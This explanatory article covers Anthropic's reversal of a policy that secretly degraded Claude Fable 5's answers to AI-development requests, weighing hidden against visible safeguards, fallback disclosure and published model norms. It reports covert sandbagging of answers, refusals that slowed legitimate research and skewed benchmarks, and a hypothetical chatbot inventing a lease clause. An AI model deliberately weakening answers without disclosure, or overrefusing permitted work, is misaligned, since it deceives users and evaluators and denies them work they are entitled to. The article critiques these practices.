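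Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic would gain power by still using its best model for frontier research while holding back everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared the limits would slow work on AI for cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

On June 10, Anthropic told Goldman that it would make the safeguards visible, and apologized for having "made the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a fuller statement, in which Anthropic promised that flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 and that users would see this every time. Anthropic revised the system card on June 11.

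### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic restricts these requests because it worries about speeding up AI development as a whole, and in particular about helping other developers build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. In the revised card, it acknowledges that it is uncertain how severe these risks are and notes that its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the card, describes these reasons as legitimate even if they are partly commercial, but calls the original approach a serious mistake.

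Anthropic hid the safeguards for practical reasons. A visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and building one takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, with very few false positives, and would let it release the model sooner. After the reversal, the company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the system.

The rain service has no such reason for silence, because nobody can exploit a notice that the radar is down. A notice had a real drawback for Anthropic, but a false positive also does more harm when it is hidden. A researcher whose harmless request gets a weakened answer may build on it for weeks, while one who sees a notice can take the work to another tool. Even if the visible safeguard wrongly flags five times as many requests as the hidden one, it does less total harm to these users as long as each visible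 false positive does less than a fifth of the harm of a hidden one.

The hidden version of the safeguard also gave users reason to doubt answers it hadn't affected. A researcher who knew about the policy and got a poor answer about training a model couldn't tell whether the safeguard had weakened Fable 5 or the model had made an ordinary mistake. Anthropic did disclose the policy, but in a 319-page document. As with a status page, users could learn from it that some answers would be worse, but not which ones.

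Falling back to Opus 4.8 solves that problem and gives users an idea of how much performance they lose. An Anthropic executive told Goldman that Fable 5 performed 10 to 20 points better than Opus 4.8 and other leading models. Users had no such comparison for the deliberately weakened Fable 5.

How users learn of the switch depends on where they use the model. The revised card describes three arrangements:

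| Where | What happens to a flagged request | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's website and apps | Opus answers | The user sees which model answered |
| Messages API, for developers' own programs | No answer by default; developers can opt in to a fallback model | A reason for the refusal, or a record of the fallback in the response |
| Some other Claude interfaces | Opus answers, and users can't change this | The session records an event |

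The default for developers is therefore to return a notice instead of an answer. If a developer chooses the fallback, the flag goes to the developer's program, and the person reading the answer sees it only if that program passes it on.

People who evaluate models also need to know when a fallback model answered. In its comparison of Claude models on a set of medical questions, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* used Claude Opus 5 to answer whatever Fable 5.1 refused, so the score is for the two models combined. It left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three life-science tests because they refused most of the questions. Without these details, readers of a ranking would credit or blame Fable 5.1 for another model's answers, or would not know that some models were left out.

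### What the developers' norms cover

Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's document, Claude's constitution, directly addresses weakened answers. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, an essay from the research organization Forethought, quotes a passage from it under which Claude should either help as well as it can or make its shortcomings clear, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability.

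The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec take a broader approach, telling the assistant not to mislead users and treating deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as lying by omission. Under both documents, a chatbot that couldn't open the tenant's lease should make that clear, and answering "60 days, under clause 14" would break both norms. The constitution's wording fits the Fable 5 case more closely because it covers the quality of help as well as the truth of statements.

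But both passages are about what the model does. In the Fable 5 case, the weakening came from the system Anthropic built around the model, possibly with no sign of it in the conversation. Forethought argues that the measure plausibly ran contrary to the constitution, even though Anthropic had not changed the text. A company could likewise train an impartial model and then use the surrounding system to bias its answers on one subject or for one group of users.

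Forethought proposes that companies apply their published standards to the whole deployed system, or write a separate "system spec" for it. Companies could also pledge to prominently disclose every intervention that alters answers under certain conditions. Employees could then cite a clear standard when reporting a breach. Outsiders would still struggle to check this pledge, because a hidden change can affect very few people and disappear quickly. Forethought therefore expects independent verification to replace voluntary promises eventually.
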